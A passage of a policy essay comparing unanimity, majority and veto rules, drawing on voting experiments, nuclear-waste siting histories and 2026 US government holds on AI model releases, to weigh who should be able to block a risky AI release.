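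The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, had a rule that a defendant in a capital case went free if all the judges voted to convict. Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, interprets the rule as a defence against a ruler who controls the judges, since a controlled court would convict unanimously, which a free court rarely does. A developer might similarly pressure the people who assess its models.

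A developer that knew about such a rule could try to arrange a token refusal, although Dewan argues that this would cost more than forcing a unanimous verdict. A simpler precaution is to occasionally give the assessors a model already known to be dangerous. If all five approve it, their approval of other models deserves little trust.

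## Laboratory experiments on unanimity and majority rule

Economists have tested the decision-cost model and the theory of strategic voting by paying volunteers, mostly students, to bargain and vote. Requiring unanimity did fairly little harm when groups were dividing money. It did much more harm when members had to pool weak evidence, because one doubtful member could block a good proposal. Letting members vote "no" without vetoing the proposal prevented most of that harm.

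### Dividing a pot of money

In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2013) put 48 people at Oxford into groups of three and gave each group £20 to divide. Everyone proposed a split and voted on all three proposals, and a computer then picked one to count. That proposal needed two votes to pass under majority rule and three under unanimity. If it failed, the pot shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Participants played 15 times in changing groups, and one randomly chosen game set their pay.

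The standard theory of this game predicts no delay under either rule. After one failure, £18 is left, so each member can expect £6 on average from the next round. A proposer should therefore offer £6 to each person whose vote they need, and those people should accept at once. The proposer would keep £14 under majority rule and £8 under unanimity.

In practice, 87% of first-round proposals passed under majority rule but only 70% under unanimity. Proposers also tried to keep less than predicted. Under majority rule they typically kept about 60% of the pot instead of the predicted 70%, and under unanimity almost all proposed a nearly equal split.

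Under majority rule, 78% of proposals in the last ten games gave one member nothing, so each participant had about a one-in-four chance of being that person. Under unanimity, nearly every proposal gave everyone a share of at least 30%. Buchanan and Tullock's trade-off between being overruled and failing to agree therefore appeared even in groups of three.

In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) repeated the experiment with 101 people, in groups of three sharing £20 or groups of seven sharing £50. This time, each failure halved the pot. The last column multiplies the failure rate by half the pot.

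| Group and rule | First-round proposals that passed | Average loss from first-round failures |
|---|---|---|
| Three, majority | 88% | £1.20 of £20 |
| Three, unanimity | 74% | £2.60 of £20 |
| Seven, majority | 75% | £6.25 of £50 |
| Seven, unanimity | 67% | £8.25 of £50 |

Groups of three lost an extra 7% of the pot under unanimity compared with majority rule, and groups of seven lost an extra 4%. The gap didn't widen as groups grew, although Buchanan and Tullock had expected it to. But each combination of rule and group size had only two sessions. When Miller and Vanberg allowed for people in the same session influencing one another, even the overall difference between the rules was only weakly significant.

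People in larger groups partly offset the need for more votes by agreeing more often. Under unanimity, members voted for other people's proposals 84% of the time in groups of three and 91% in groups of seven. Groups of seven reached agreement more often than the 57% (0.91⁶) expected if refusals were independent, because refusals were concentrated on the stingiest proposals. This result modestly favors unanimity, at least in small groups.

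### Does holding out pay?

Holdouts have more power under unanimity, and participants in the 2013 experiment used that power. When offered the smallest share they should accept in theory, they refused 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% of the time under majority rule. They accepted about 90% of more generous offers under both rules.

Members who held out gained very little. Miller and Vanberg looked at 22 cases under unanimity in which a member voted against the proposal that counted. On average, these members rejected 28% of the pot in the first round and were offered 32% in the next. But the delay cost the group £2, shrinking the pot from £20 to £18, so the members turned down about £5.60 and were then offered about £5.76, a gain of 16 pence if the new proposal passed.

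The later experiment found less sign of toughness. Among members offered something less than an equal share, the acceptance rates were as follows:

| Group size | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 54% | 57% |
| Seven | 51% | 75% |

In groups of seven, people were more willing to accept a poor offer when they had a veto, the opposite of what the holdout argument predicts. The comparison is a little unfair to majority rule, because in a group of three, a member of a winning pair can reasonably expect half the pot, not a third. When Miller and Vanberg used that higher benchmark, participants in groups of three were tougher under unanimity, but those in groups of seven still weren't.

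People seem to refuse proposals less often when each failure shrinks the pot they are dividing, although a larger loss may not discourage refusals much more. Miller and Vanberg cite an experiment by Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli in which proposals failed more often when the pot did not shrink. In Miller and Vanberg's own groups of three, unanimous agreement was almost as common when a failed proposal destroyed 10% of the pot as when it destroyed half.

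Everyone in these groups was worse off when agreement was delayed. In a vote on an AI release, a bloc that expects no benefit from the model loses nothing by waiting, so a deadline pressures the developer but not the bloc. The developer could change this by offering it benefits that shrink with time, such as early access to the model for repairing hospital software.

Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), whose experiment Miller and Vanberg describe, gave only one person in each group of three the power to block a majority. That person got a larger share, and groups took longer to agree. When everyone had a veto, groups mostly split the money evenly. A council that gave vetoes only to the countries with the largest AI companies would thus give those countries protection and a bargaining advantage over the other members.

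### Efficient decisions and early decisions

*An experimental study of the efficiency of unanimity rule and majority rule* (Dougherty, Pitts and colleagues, 2014) found that majority rule was better than unanimity at finding Pareto optimal outcomes. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can gain without someone else losing, and unanimity should be good at finding such outcomes. Participants voted on points on a plane, which can represent policies with two adjustable parts. Groups using majority rule reached the Pareto optimal area faster, left it no more often than groups using unanimity, and were more likely to finish there. An earlier version, which Dougherty and colleagues presented in 2009, reported that giving participants complete information did not change the main result.

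A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose three blocs are setting the strictness of a safety rule on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ideal levels are 2, 4 and 9, and the current level is 10. Any level from 2 to 9 is Pareto optimal. A majority would accept any proposal below 10, so a randomly chosen proposal has a 70% chance of both passing and being Pareto optimal. Under unanimity, that chance falls to 10% because the third bloc rejects anything below 8.

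But if the majority chooses level 3, the third bloc ends up six points from its ideal instead of one. This result is Pareto optimal, even though the bloc is much worse off than before. Dougherty and colleagues' finding therefore strongly supports the claim that unanimity is slow, but it is weak evidence against using unanimity to protect people in danger.

A slow decision is sometimes the right one. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) studied groups of three dividing a pot that could grow if they waited. If the pot is £100 now and will be £140 in the next and final round, each member can expect about £47 from waiting.

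- Under majority rule, today's proposer can offer one partner £47 and keep £53. Both accept, the third member gets nothing, and the group gives up £40.
- Under unanimity, the proposer would have to pay two people £47 each and would keep only £6, so the proposer waits.

The experiment supported the prediction that unanimity is more efficient in cases like this. It also showed no difference between the rules where theory predicted none. However, groups using majority rule shared more equally and left people out less often than the theory predicted.

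This result is directly relevant to releases that more testing would make safer. A majority may prefer to release a model now because its members will collect most of the early revenue while others bear most of the extra danger. If release requires everyone's consent, the majority has to take that danger into account.

Requiring unanimity within each party may nevertheless make cooperation between parties harder. Sauermann and Glassmann (2014) had groups decide how much to contribute to a public good. Groups using majority rule contributed about as much as individuals did, but groups using unanimity contributed significantly less. An alliance might likewise contribute less to shared safety research if all its members must agree before it pays.

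### Voting on uncertain evidence

When members want the same result, requiring unanimity doesn't necessarily slow them down. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, Blinder and Morgan had groups solve a statistical puzzle and run a simulated monetary policy, and found no significant difference in decision time between unanimity and majority rule. That suggests much of the delay in the bargaining experiments came from dividing the money.

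The greater danger for such groups is losing information. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, used juries of three and six to test Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction that unanimity leads some jurors to convict against their own evidence. Many jurors did, but the juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the theory.

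Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both results by assuming that people vote strategically but make mistakes. A mistaken vote to acquit rarely changes the verdict under majority rule, but under unanimity it always prevents a conviction, whether the defendant is innocent or guilty.

Later experiments found similar behavior. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used larger juries and found that people vote strategically, but generally less than the theory predicts. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* (Li and Suzuki, 2015), participants voted strategically even though they weren't told how reliable their evidence was. This makes the finding more relevant to AI, because nobody knows exactly how often a safety test misses a dangerous capability.

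Requiring consensus can also make people more honest. Breitmoser and Valasek (2017) studied committees whose members face personal consequences for how they vote, such as blame for an unpopular "no". Under majority rule, each member can leave the unpopular vote to somebody else. If the committee needs unanimity both to approve and to reject, everyone shares responsibility equally, and members have more reason to report what they know. The paper's laboratory experiment supported this. AI assessors whose careers depend on a developer's goodwill may be in a similar position.

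### Majority rule with a separate veto

Under unanimity, an assessor with a mildly worrying test result must either vote "no" and block the release on weak evidence, or vote "yes" and hide the result from everyone else. In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) tested a rule that lets members vote "yes", "no" or "veto". A proposal passes if "yes" votes outnumber "no" votes and nobody vetoes. Any member can still block a proposal alone, but can also vote "no" to express a doubt and let the group weigh it.

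The experiment involved 864 people in Bonn, in groups of nine. For each group, a computer secretly chose a blue or a red jar, and each member saw one ball from it. The group then voted, without talking, on which jar it was. In five of the 50 rounds, each member earned €2.50 if the group was right and €0.25 if it was wrong. The blue jar can stand for a safe model, the red jar for a dangerous one, and each ball for one assessor's test.

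In one setting, each test was right 70% of the time. In the other, a bad result was close to proof that a model was dangerous, because dangerous models produced one in 30% of tests and safe models in only 1%. The table gives the share of wrong decisions in the last 25 rounds.

| Rule | Tests right 70% of the time | Bad result close to proof |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
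| Majority with a separate veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |

With weak tests, groups made three times as many mistakes under unanimity as under the separate veto. Nearly all the mistakes under unanimity were decisions to block safe models, so these groups must have blocked about three-quarters of safe models. The theory had predicted that 34% of decisions would be wrong and that a fifth of dangerous models would get through. But members with a bad test result blocked the release 47% of the time, about twice the predicted rate. Bouton and colleagues note that Guarnaschelli and colleagues, and later Goeree and Yariv (2011), also found more blocking than the theory predicts.

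When a bad result was nearly conclusive, majority rule performed worst, because one or two alarmed members out of nine could not stop the rest. Unanimity and the separate veto both did much better, with no statistically significant difference between them.

The separate veto worked in both settings because people adapted their use of it. Members with a bad result vetoed 2% of the time when tests were weak and 84% when a bad result was nearly conclusive. In theory, the rule can always do at least as well as majority rule or unanimity, since a group can copy the first by never vetoing and the second by never casting a plain "no". The risk is that the rule becomes unanimity again if everybody expects doubters to veto.

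### Labels and stray vetoes

The wording of the choices strongly affected the results. Bouton and colleagues ran the same rule with different labels, so that "abstain" counted as a plain "no" and an ordinary vote for red blocked the proposal. With weak tests, wrong decisions rose from 12.7% to 36.3%, almost the rate under unanimity. Members with a bad result blocked the proposal 28% of the time instead of 2%, apparently because voting for red looked like the natural response to a red ball. A ballot for AI assessors should therefore call an ordinary objection "no" and a veto "veto".

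Even with good labels, the rule may not suit large groups. When tests were weak, about 1% of votes on safe models were vetoes. If members veto independently at that rate, a group of nine will cast at least one veto on a safe model about 9% of the time, and a group of a hundred will do so 65% of the time. The separate veto is therefore promising for a small panel or council, but not for a public vote.

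This rule doesn't stop holdouts either, because a bloc that wants a larger payment can threaten to veto just as it can under unanimity. The members of these groups had a common goal, so they had no reason to do this. The rule is best suited to assessors who have no financial interest in the result, with compensation negotiated separately.

### When the two mistakes are not equally bad

Bouton and colleagues counted approving a dangerous model and blocking a safe one as equally serious, which makes unanimity look worse than it would for a capability that could cause a catastrophe. The voting frequencies from the weak-test setting imply that majority rule would release about 13% of dangerous models and block 12% of safe ones, while unanimity would release about 2% of dangerous models. Unanimous groups were wrong 38.3% of the time overall, so they blocked about 75% of safe models (2 × 38.3 −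 2). If safe and dangerous models are equally common, unanimity is better when releasing a dangerous model is more than about six times as bad as blocking a safe one.

Raising the threshold while keeping the separate veto might work even better. Suppose a model is released only if at least six of nine members vote "yes" and none vetoes, and every member votes according to their own test result. The panel would release 2.5% of dangerous models, about the same as under unanimity, but block only 27% of safe ones. Stray vetoes at the rate seen in the laboratory would raise the share of safe models blocked to about a third. Members would have no reason to vote against their own tests as long as they considered a harmful release between 2.3 and 12.7 times as bad as a wrongful block.

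That calculation assumes people vote the same way when the stakes are higher, which the experiments cannot confirm. A participant who made a mistake in Bonn gave up €2.25 and could try again a minute later with feedback. People deciding about a catastrophe would get no such practice, and might veto much more readily. They would also know less about their own stakes. The bargainers at Oxford knew exactly how much money was at stake, whereas a hospital can only guess how much an attack would harm it.

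Another limitation of the bargaining experiments, which Miller and Vanberg acknowledge, is that no proposal could take money away from anyone. The worst a majority could do was leave somebody with nothing from that game, so the experiments measured the difficulty of reaching agreement much better than the harm that a veto is meant to prevent. Participants also bargained silently through computers, and Miller and Vanberg expected more delay under unanimity if participants could state demands beforehand.

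## Communities with a veto over hazardous facilities

Nuclear waste disposal provides some of the best field evidence on vetoes over a real danger. Spent reactor fuel stays hazardous for more than 100,000 years, and governments with a settled plan intend to bury it hundreds of metres underground. A whole country uses the electricity, but the people near the repository bear most of the risk. Several countries have given those people the right to refuse it. Unlike the volunteers in Bonn and Oxford, they had years to think and would have to live with the result.

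### Nevada's objection

In 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain, in the Nevada desert, the only site the government could consider for a permanent nuclear waste repository. Nevada has no nuclear power plants and didn't want other states' waste. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Waste Repository Siting* explains that the state could object under a 1982 law, and that its objection would block the site unless Congress passed a resolution of approval that became law within 90 days of continuous session. A simple majority in each house was enough to pass the resolution.

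Governor Kenny Guinn objected to the site on 8 April 2002. The House approved it anyway in May, by 306 votes to 117 (Congressional Research Service, 2002). In July the Senate voted 60 to 39 to take up the question and then agreed by voice vote, according to a later Congressional Research Service update. President Bush signed *Public Law 107-200* (U.S. Congress, 2002) on 23 July, so Nevada's veto lasted 106 days. Nevada then had two of the 435 representatives and two of the 100 senators, and most of the others had good reason to want the waste to go there. Buchanan and Tullock had conceded that their model fits such predictable coalitions badly.

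The waste never arrived, and Nevada kept fighting in court and before the nuclear regulator. Harry Reid, a Nevada senator who became majority leader in 2007, worked to cut off the project's money, and the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010. Acharya (2026) reports in *Congress welcomes Trump’s nuclear waste plan* that Congress last funded the site over a decade ago, although federal law still forbids permanent disposal of high-level waste anywhere else. The fuel therefore remains at reactors around the country, and the government has paid their owners more than $10 billion in damages for failing to collect it. In Buchanan and Tullock's diagram, a lower threshold reduces the effort needed to reach a decision, but Nevada shows how the losers can add to that effort by resisting after the vote.

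In 2026 the Department of Energy asked for volunteers to host "nuclear lifecycle innovation campuses", which would combine waste disposal with fuel production and other nuclear industry. Twenty-six states applied, according to *5 states advance in Energy Department’s high-stakes nuclear fuel disposal program* (Camacho, 2026). The department named five finalists in July. All five had agreed to take waste from around the country in exchange for federal help and jobs, according to *Utah is a finalist for Energy Department nuclear campus, including waste storage* (Associated Press, 2026).

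Some of this enthusiasm was fragile. One of Louisiana's senators wanted to know much more before supporting the idea. *W.Va. backs out of consideration for Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campus* (The Intermountain, 2026) reports that West Virginia joined the programme in September and had left by the end of the month, after its governor said the state would not be a dumping ground. In early December the department chose Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma to begin drafting host agreements, according to Patel's *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* (2026). So far the volunteers are state governments, which risk little by applying. Winning consent will be harder once residents near a particular site see the terms.

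Yucca Mountain is still the only legal site. The White House wants Congress to change that, and *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026) describes a bill from Nevada's two senators that would rule the mountain out permanently.

### Finland and Sweden

Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 lets a municipality refuse to host a nuclear waste repository, and neither the government nor parliament can overrule it. In January 2000 the council of Eurajoki, which already had two reactors, voted 20 to 7 to accept one. Parliament approved the project the following year by 159 votes to 3.

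Eurajoki gained property tax revenue and jobs. The waste company, Posiva, also lent the municipality money for a new home for the elderly and rented the historic mansion that had housed the previous one. Posiva has since dug the repository, called Onkalo, more than 400 metres down. It applied for an operating licence in December 2021 and in August 2024 began a trial run of the burial process without spent fuel.

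Sweden took longer to find a host for its nuclear waste. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Stakeholder involvement in Swedish nuclear waste management* (2007) traces the voluntary approach to 1992, when the waste company, SKB, wrote to every municipality in the country. Two in the far north, Storuman and Malå, agreed to feasibility studies, but their residents then voted in referendums against going further. SKB turned to places that already had nuclear facilities. In 2009 it chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, over a site in Oskarshamn.

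The Swedish procedure separates the safety review from the municipality's consent. The radiation regulator and an environmental court examine the application, while the municipal council decides whether to use its veto, according to a presentation for the European Economic and Social Committee, EESC (2024). Sweden's nuclear waste fund also paid for the municipalities to hire staff and experts, so they did not have to rely on what SKB told them.

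Oskarshamn had a say as well as Östhammar because it would get the plant that seals the fuel in copper canisters. Its council agreed in June 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *Swedish municipality gives approval for fuel repository*. Östhammar's council agreed in October 2020 by 38 votes to 7, with 3 abstentions, NucNet (2020) reported. In a local poll earlier that year, 82% of respondents had supported the plan, according to the British government's news story *Swedish community votes ‘yes’ for a Geological Disposal Facility*.

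The Swedish environmental group MKG, in *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel*, reports that some councillors questioned the hurry and wanted to wait for the results of an experiment on how the copper canisters age underground. They lost, and Östhammar's "yes" bound them and everyone who agreed with them. A municipal veto protects a municipality from national decisions without protecting the minority within it.

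In 2009, SKB and its owners agreed to put SEK 1.5 to 2 billion into the two municipalities, with a quarter going to the one that got the repository and three-quarters to the one that didn't. That split makes sense only if both sides thought the repository would benefit its host by bringing jobs, and saw the larger share as compensation for missing out.

The government issued its permits in January 2022, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Sweden issues permits for spent fuel repository, encapsulation plant* (2022), and SKB began work on the site in January 2025. Swedish law has an exception to the municipal veto, which the government didn't need to use in Östhammar. The government may approve a waste facility against a municipality's wishes if the national need is great enough and it can't find a suitable site in a more willing place.

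### Canada's search for a willing host

Canada went further and looked for a nuclear waste site only among communities that volunteered. In 2010 the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), funded by the companies that produce the waste, invited communities to come forward and promised to build only where it had informed and willing hosts. Twenty-two communities entered the process. By 2020 two areas remained, both in Ontario, and in each the NWMO wanted the agreement of a municipality and an Indigenous nation.

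In the small town of Ignace, 77% of those who took part in a 2024 poll supported hosting the repository, and in July the council agreed to host it. South Bruce, a farming municipality, approved the repository in an October referendum by 51.2% to 48.8%. Under the agreements, Ignace was to receive about C$170 million over some 80 years and South Bruce C$418 million over 138 years.

Agreement from the Indigenous nations was harder to obtain. The South Bruce site needed the consent of the Saugeen Ojibway Nation, which had not yet voted. The Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation voted in November to proceed to detailed study of the other site, and the NWMO chose that site ten days later. The nation stressed that its vote was not final approval, and it will carry out its own assessment alongside the federal one.

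The choice of hosts was disputed too. Ignace is about 40 kilometres from the site. Eagle Lake First Nation, which regards the site as part of its own territory, went to court because the NWMO had not treated it as a host. A willing-host process requires someone to decide which communities must consent, and in Canada the NWMO made that decision even though it wanted to build the repository.

### The Swiss compensation study

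All of these hosts expected to benefit financially. The best-known study of such payments, *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, suggests that offering money can backfire. It describes interviews with 305 residents of central Switzerland in 1993, when the village of Wolfenschiessen was a leading candidate for a repository for low- and intermediate-level waste.

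Interviewers first asked whether people would accept the waste repository in their community, and 50.8% (about 155 people) said yes. They then repeated the question, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to pay every resident of the host community. The annual payment they mentioned varied from person to person and was equivalent to about $2,200, $4,300 or $6,500. Support fell to 24.6% (about 75 people), and the size of the payment made no significant difference. When interviewers offered more money, up to $8,700, to those who had refused, only one person changed their mind.

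Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's explanation is that payment crowds out civic duty. Suppose a resident puts the worry and inconvenience of hosting the repository at 100, but feels that somebody has to take the waste and values doing their share at 120. They say yes. A payment of 60 would make them more willing if their sense of duty stayed the same. But if the offer makes hosting feel like a sale rather than a duty, the 120 disappears, and they compare 60 with 100 and say no.

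The study also addresses two other explanations. People might have taken a generous offer as a sign of greater danger, but only about 6% made that connection. They might have been holding out for more money, but then the higher offers should have persuaded more than one of them.

A second survey, of 206 residents elsewhere in Switzerland, comes closest to a replication. According to *Crowding-out*, a 2013 post on the blog Solving for Pattern, support there fell from 41.0% to 27.4%, about half the drop in the first survey. In the United States, Howard Kunreuther, who had earlier helped design the siting auction for towns, and Douglas Easterling found in 1990 that offering Nevadans tax rebates of up to $5,000 a year did little to raise support for Yucca Mountain, though support didn't halve.

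The most serious challenge to the study is Wolfenschiessen's actual vote in June 1994, when 63% voted yes with compensation on offer. According to Année Politique Suisse, the village had negotiated a deal worth CHF 3.5 million a year for 40 years. For its roughly 2,100 residents, that came to about CHF 1,700 each per year, less than the smallest offer in the survey (CHF 2,500).

Several differences could reconcile the two results. The survey offered individuals hypothetical money, whereas the actual payment went to the community after negotiation. *Compensating for Public Harms* (2002), by Carol Mansfield and colleagues, argues that people prefer public goods to cash as compensation for this kind of harm, perhaps because a new school feels less like a bribe. The same people also answered both survey questions, and they may have felt that a second "yes" would make them look as if they could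 be bought. Research on payments in other areas is also divided, and some incentives have increased blood donation.

The study is therefore good evidence that how an offer is made matters, but only weak evidence that compensation reduces consent in a real vote. The study may apply even less to AI. A Swiss resident could see hosting waste from the country's own power stations as a civic duty, but few people feel a duty to bear risks for a software company, so a payment would crowd out little goodwill.

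### The village and the canton

Wolfenschiessen didn't get its repository, because the surrounding canton of Nidwalden, whose voters controlled the permit to dig, also had to agree. The deal offered the cantonal electricity company free power worth about as much each year as the village's payment, but 52.5% of voters refused in June 1995, according to *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*.

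In 2002 the developers returned with a more limited test project. This time 57.5% of the canton voted no, although the village was again in favour, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The head of Nagra, the national waste organisation, told Swissinfo that he hoped parliament would take the veto away from the cantons. The nuclear industry objected that a canton with 28,000 eligible voters could decide for the whole country.

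Parliament abolished the cantonal veto. But when Nidwalden's voters gave their opinion on the site again, nearly 80% opposed it, as World Nuclear News' *Local voters in favour of new Swiss plant* reports. Opposition had grown at each of the three votes. Nagra eventually chose a different site, in the canton of Zurich near the German border, and applied for a licence there in 2024. Residents of Germany have no vote on that site.

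The community consents if the boundary is drawn around the village but refuses if it is drawn around the whole canton. Neither boundary is obviously wrong. The village was closest to the danger, but it also received the largest payment per person, and people just outside it had some reason to worry about what their neighbours were agreeing to.

The table compares the five repository projects.

| Project | Who could refuse | Who could overrule a refusal | Position |
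|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, United States | State of Nevada | Congress, by simple majority | Unbuilt and unfunded |
| Eurajoki, Finland | Municipal council | Nobody | Repository dug; trial run began in 2024 |
| Östhammar, Sweden | Municipal council | The government, in narrow circumstances | Site work began in 2025 |
| Ignace area, Canada | Municipality and First Nation | Nobody, under the NWMO's promise | Site chosen in 2024 |
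| Wellenberg, Switzerland | Voters of the canton | Nobody, until parliament changed the law | Abandoned |

The two most advanced projects are in countries where the host could refuse, and the only project that a legislature forced on an unwilling host has stalled. These cases suggest that a veto need not stop a hazardous project if the developer can look for another host. They don't show that vetoes speed projects up, because Eurajoki and Östhammar had lived with reactors for decades, many of their residents worked in the industry, and the developers went there partly because they expected the communities to agree.

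### A balloon test without a legal veto

Newer technologies can face opposition from people who have no formal veto. Harvard researchers planned an experiment called SCoPEx to study solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. They intended to release no more than a couple of kilograms of a mineral such as calcium carbonate from a balloon, far too little to affect the climate. They first wanted to test the equipment over northern Sweden in June 2021 without releasing anything.

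In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in four countries, joined three Swedish environmental groups in asking for the flight to be cancelled. They complained that nobody had consulted the Saami, but they objected mainly to the technology the test might lead to, which they thought could have catastrophic side effects and weaken efforts to cut emissions. The project's advisory committee recommended waiting until the researchers had talked to the Swedish public, and the team called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

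The objectors had no legal power to stop the balloon. They succeeded because the university cared about its reputation and had set up a committee to listen to them. By contrast, a start-up called Make Sunsets launched balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 without asking permission, and the Mexican government announced a ban only afterwards.

Informal vetoes restrain the most careful actors first, because an AI developer that announces its plans and consults the public is easier to stop than a rival that says nothing until release day. It can also be unclear what people are consenting to. The proposed SCoPEx balloon flight would have endangered almost nobody, but objectors were concerned that it might bring the use of solar geoengineering closer. People asked to approve a modest AI model could reasonably treat the decision as a vote on the models that would follow.

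### Data centres on the ballot

Data centres are a part of AI that has a fixed location. On 3 November 2026 American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the centres in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The news outlet Capital B, in *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), names Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win.

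Twenty-six states offered to host nuclear waste in the same year, but the comparison is unfair in two ways. State officials made the nuclear offers, whereas residents voted on the data centres. And a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the 41 results are weak evidence of how a typical town would vote.

Capital B reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. A local vote is a sensible way to handle these complaints, as it would be for factory smoke. But it is poorly suited to the danger of the AI models that run in data centres. If a town keeps a data centre out, the developer can build it elsewhere, and the finished model will still reach the town's hospital.

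### One willing host, or all of them

A repository needs only one willing host. Suppose each of the 26 American states that applied has a one-in-ten chance of giving final consent, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one agrees is 94%. A model released over the internet would expose all 26 states at once, so a unanimity rule would require all of them to agree. Even if each had a nine-in-ten chance of agreeing, the chance that all 26 would agree is only 6%.

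The most encouraging part of the nuclear record is that a refusal left other sites available. When Storuman and Malå refused, SKB could go to Forsmark. An AI developer refused by one country can't move the risk elsewhere in the same way. It can block access from certain places, but an attacker abroad could still target a hospital in the country that refused.

The boundary problem, deciding who should have a say, also gets worse with AI. Swiss villagers, their canton and German towns across the border could all claim a stake in an underground facility, but almost everyone can claim a stake in high-risk AI. The complaint that 28,000 voters were deciding for a whole country would become a complaint that one small state was deciding for the world.

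Time is another obstacle. Östhammar's council voted eleven years after SKB chose the site, and used those years to hire experts and question the plans. Leading AI developers release new models every few months. If each model needed a process like Sweden's, it would be obsolete before the vote. Communities could instead consent to rules for a class of capabilities, as Buchanan proposed, and spend years on that decision rather than on each model.

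A veto is in one respect easier to justify for AI than for nuclear waste. Spent fuel already exists, so when one community refuses it, another has to live near it. Withholding a model puts no comparable burden on another community, although people go without its benefits and the developer must still keep it secure.

Two features of the better siting schemes could carry over to AI deployment. The first is paying the affected parties to check the developer's claims. A water company or a small country can't judge a model's safety from the developer's report, but a fund like Sweden's, financed by AI companies, would let it hire experts who can judge the model's safety. The second is asking for consent in stages. West Virginia could withdraw before construction began, and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation agreed to further study while keeping its right to refuse. A developer could likewise ask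 for consent to a limited trial with vetted customers, publish what went wrong, and ask again before opening access to everyone.

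## Vetoes over AI releases in the United States in 2026

In 2026 Americans voted on dozens of data centres but not on the AI models run in them. Developers decided when to release a model, and from June the Trump administration could block a release. Congress could have passed a law deciding who holds that power, but its rules let small numbers of members block a bill.

### The June holds

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity, and Fable 5, which it presented as a safer version. Officials had been nervous since the company warned earlier that year that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that hackers could use against critical networks. A few days after the launch, President Trump issued a directive that barred foreign nationals from using the new models, and Anthropic took both offline to comply.

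*OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the government relented only in part. On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department had in effect banned Mythos 5, it allowed Anthropic to supply the model to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company's work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5 stayed offline that day, although it was supposed to be the safer model. By November, a newer version, Fable 5.2, was generally available.

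Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol. At the administration's request, it limited access to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI called the limit temporary and expected to open the model more widely within weeks. In early September it released GPT-6 Astra. Irwin (2026) described this model in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* as much more capable than earlier models and harder to monitor.

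Anthropic was complying with a directive and OpenAI with a request. Under an executive order Trump signed earlier in the month, officials could vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but companies took part voluntarily and the government hadn't finished designing the process. The limit on foreign nationals resembles an export control, which requires a company to get a licence before it gives certain technology to foreigners. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that political appointees were choosing who got access, company by company, with no law, process or oversight.

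One party therefore held the veto, and it did not have to consult anyone who bore the risk. A hospital abroad, for example, had no say in whether Anthropic launched Mythos 5 or, two weeks later, in who could use the model to repair software. The directive dealt with foreigners only as possible attackers, though they could also be victims.

### What the government got for its consent

Both companies bargained with the administration. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke to Lutnick about Sol two days before the announcement. The agreed terms covered who could use the models and with what safeguards, which is roughly the package a developer would offer under Wicksell's approach. The outcome also fits Bond and Eraslan's argument that a veto can improve a proposal. But OpenAI cited its own uncertainty about the model as a reason for the stronger safeguards, so it might have added some of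 them anyway.

A party with a veto can also ask for things unrelated to safety. The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war. Both companies were exploring selling shares to the public, which made delay expensive. Trump had also floated having the government own part of the leading AI companies and give "pieces" to the American public. O'Brien doesn't report that anyone made a stake or a settlement a condition of a release, but nothing in the arrangement would have prevented it.

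Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, made the best argument against the holds. He reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon and found no risks beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed, which, if correct, means the hold protected almost nobody.

If a model would bring benefits worth $1 billion a month, a two-week hold would cost about $500 million. Against a possible disaster costing $10 trillion, the hold is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by just 0.005 percentage points. This low threshold explains why a cautious official might impose a hold on thin evidence. But if attackers can get the same help from another model, the reduction could be close to zero, and even a cheap hold would be a waste. The government published no estimate, or at least none its critics accepted, that would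 let outsiders tell the two cases apart.

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although it was the more dangerous model. This order makes more sense if the aim was to limit the number of users than if it was to limit danger, since Mythos went to a few defenders and Anthropic wanted to sell Fable to everybody. Neeman's split right would limit access in a similar way, except that in June the companies needed permission even for their first 20 customers.

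OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but by December it more or less had. Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

### One objection in the Senate

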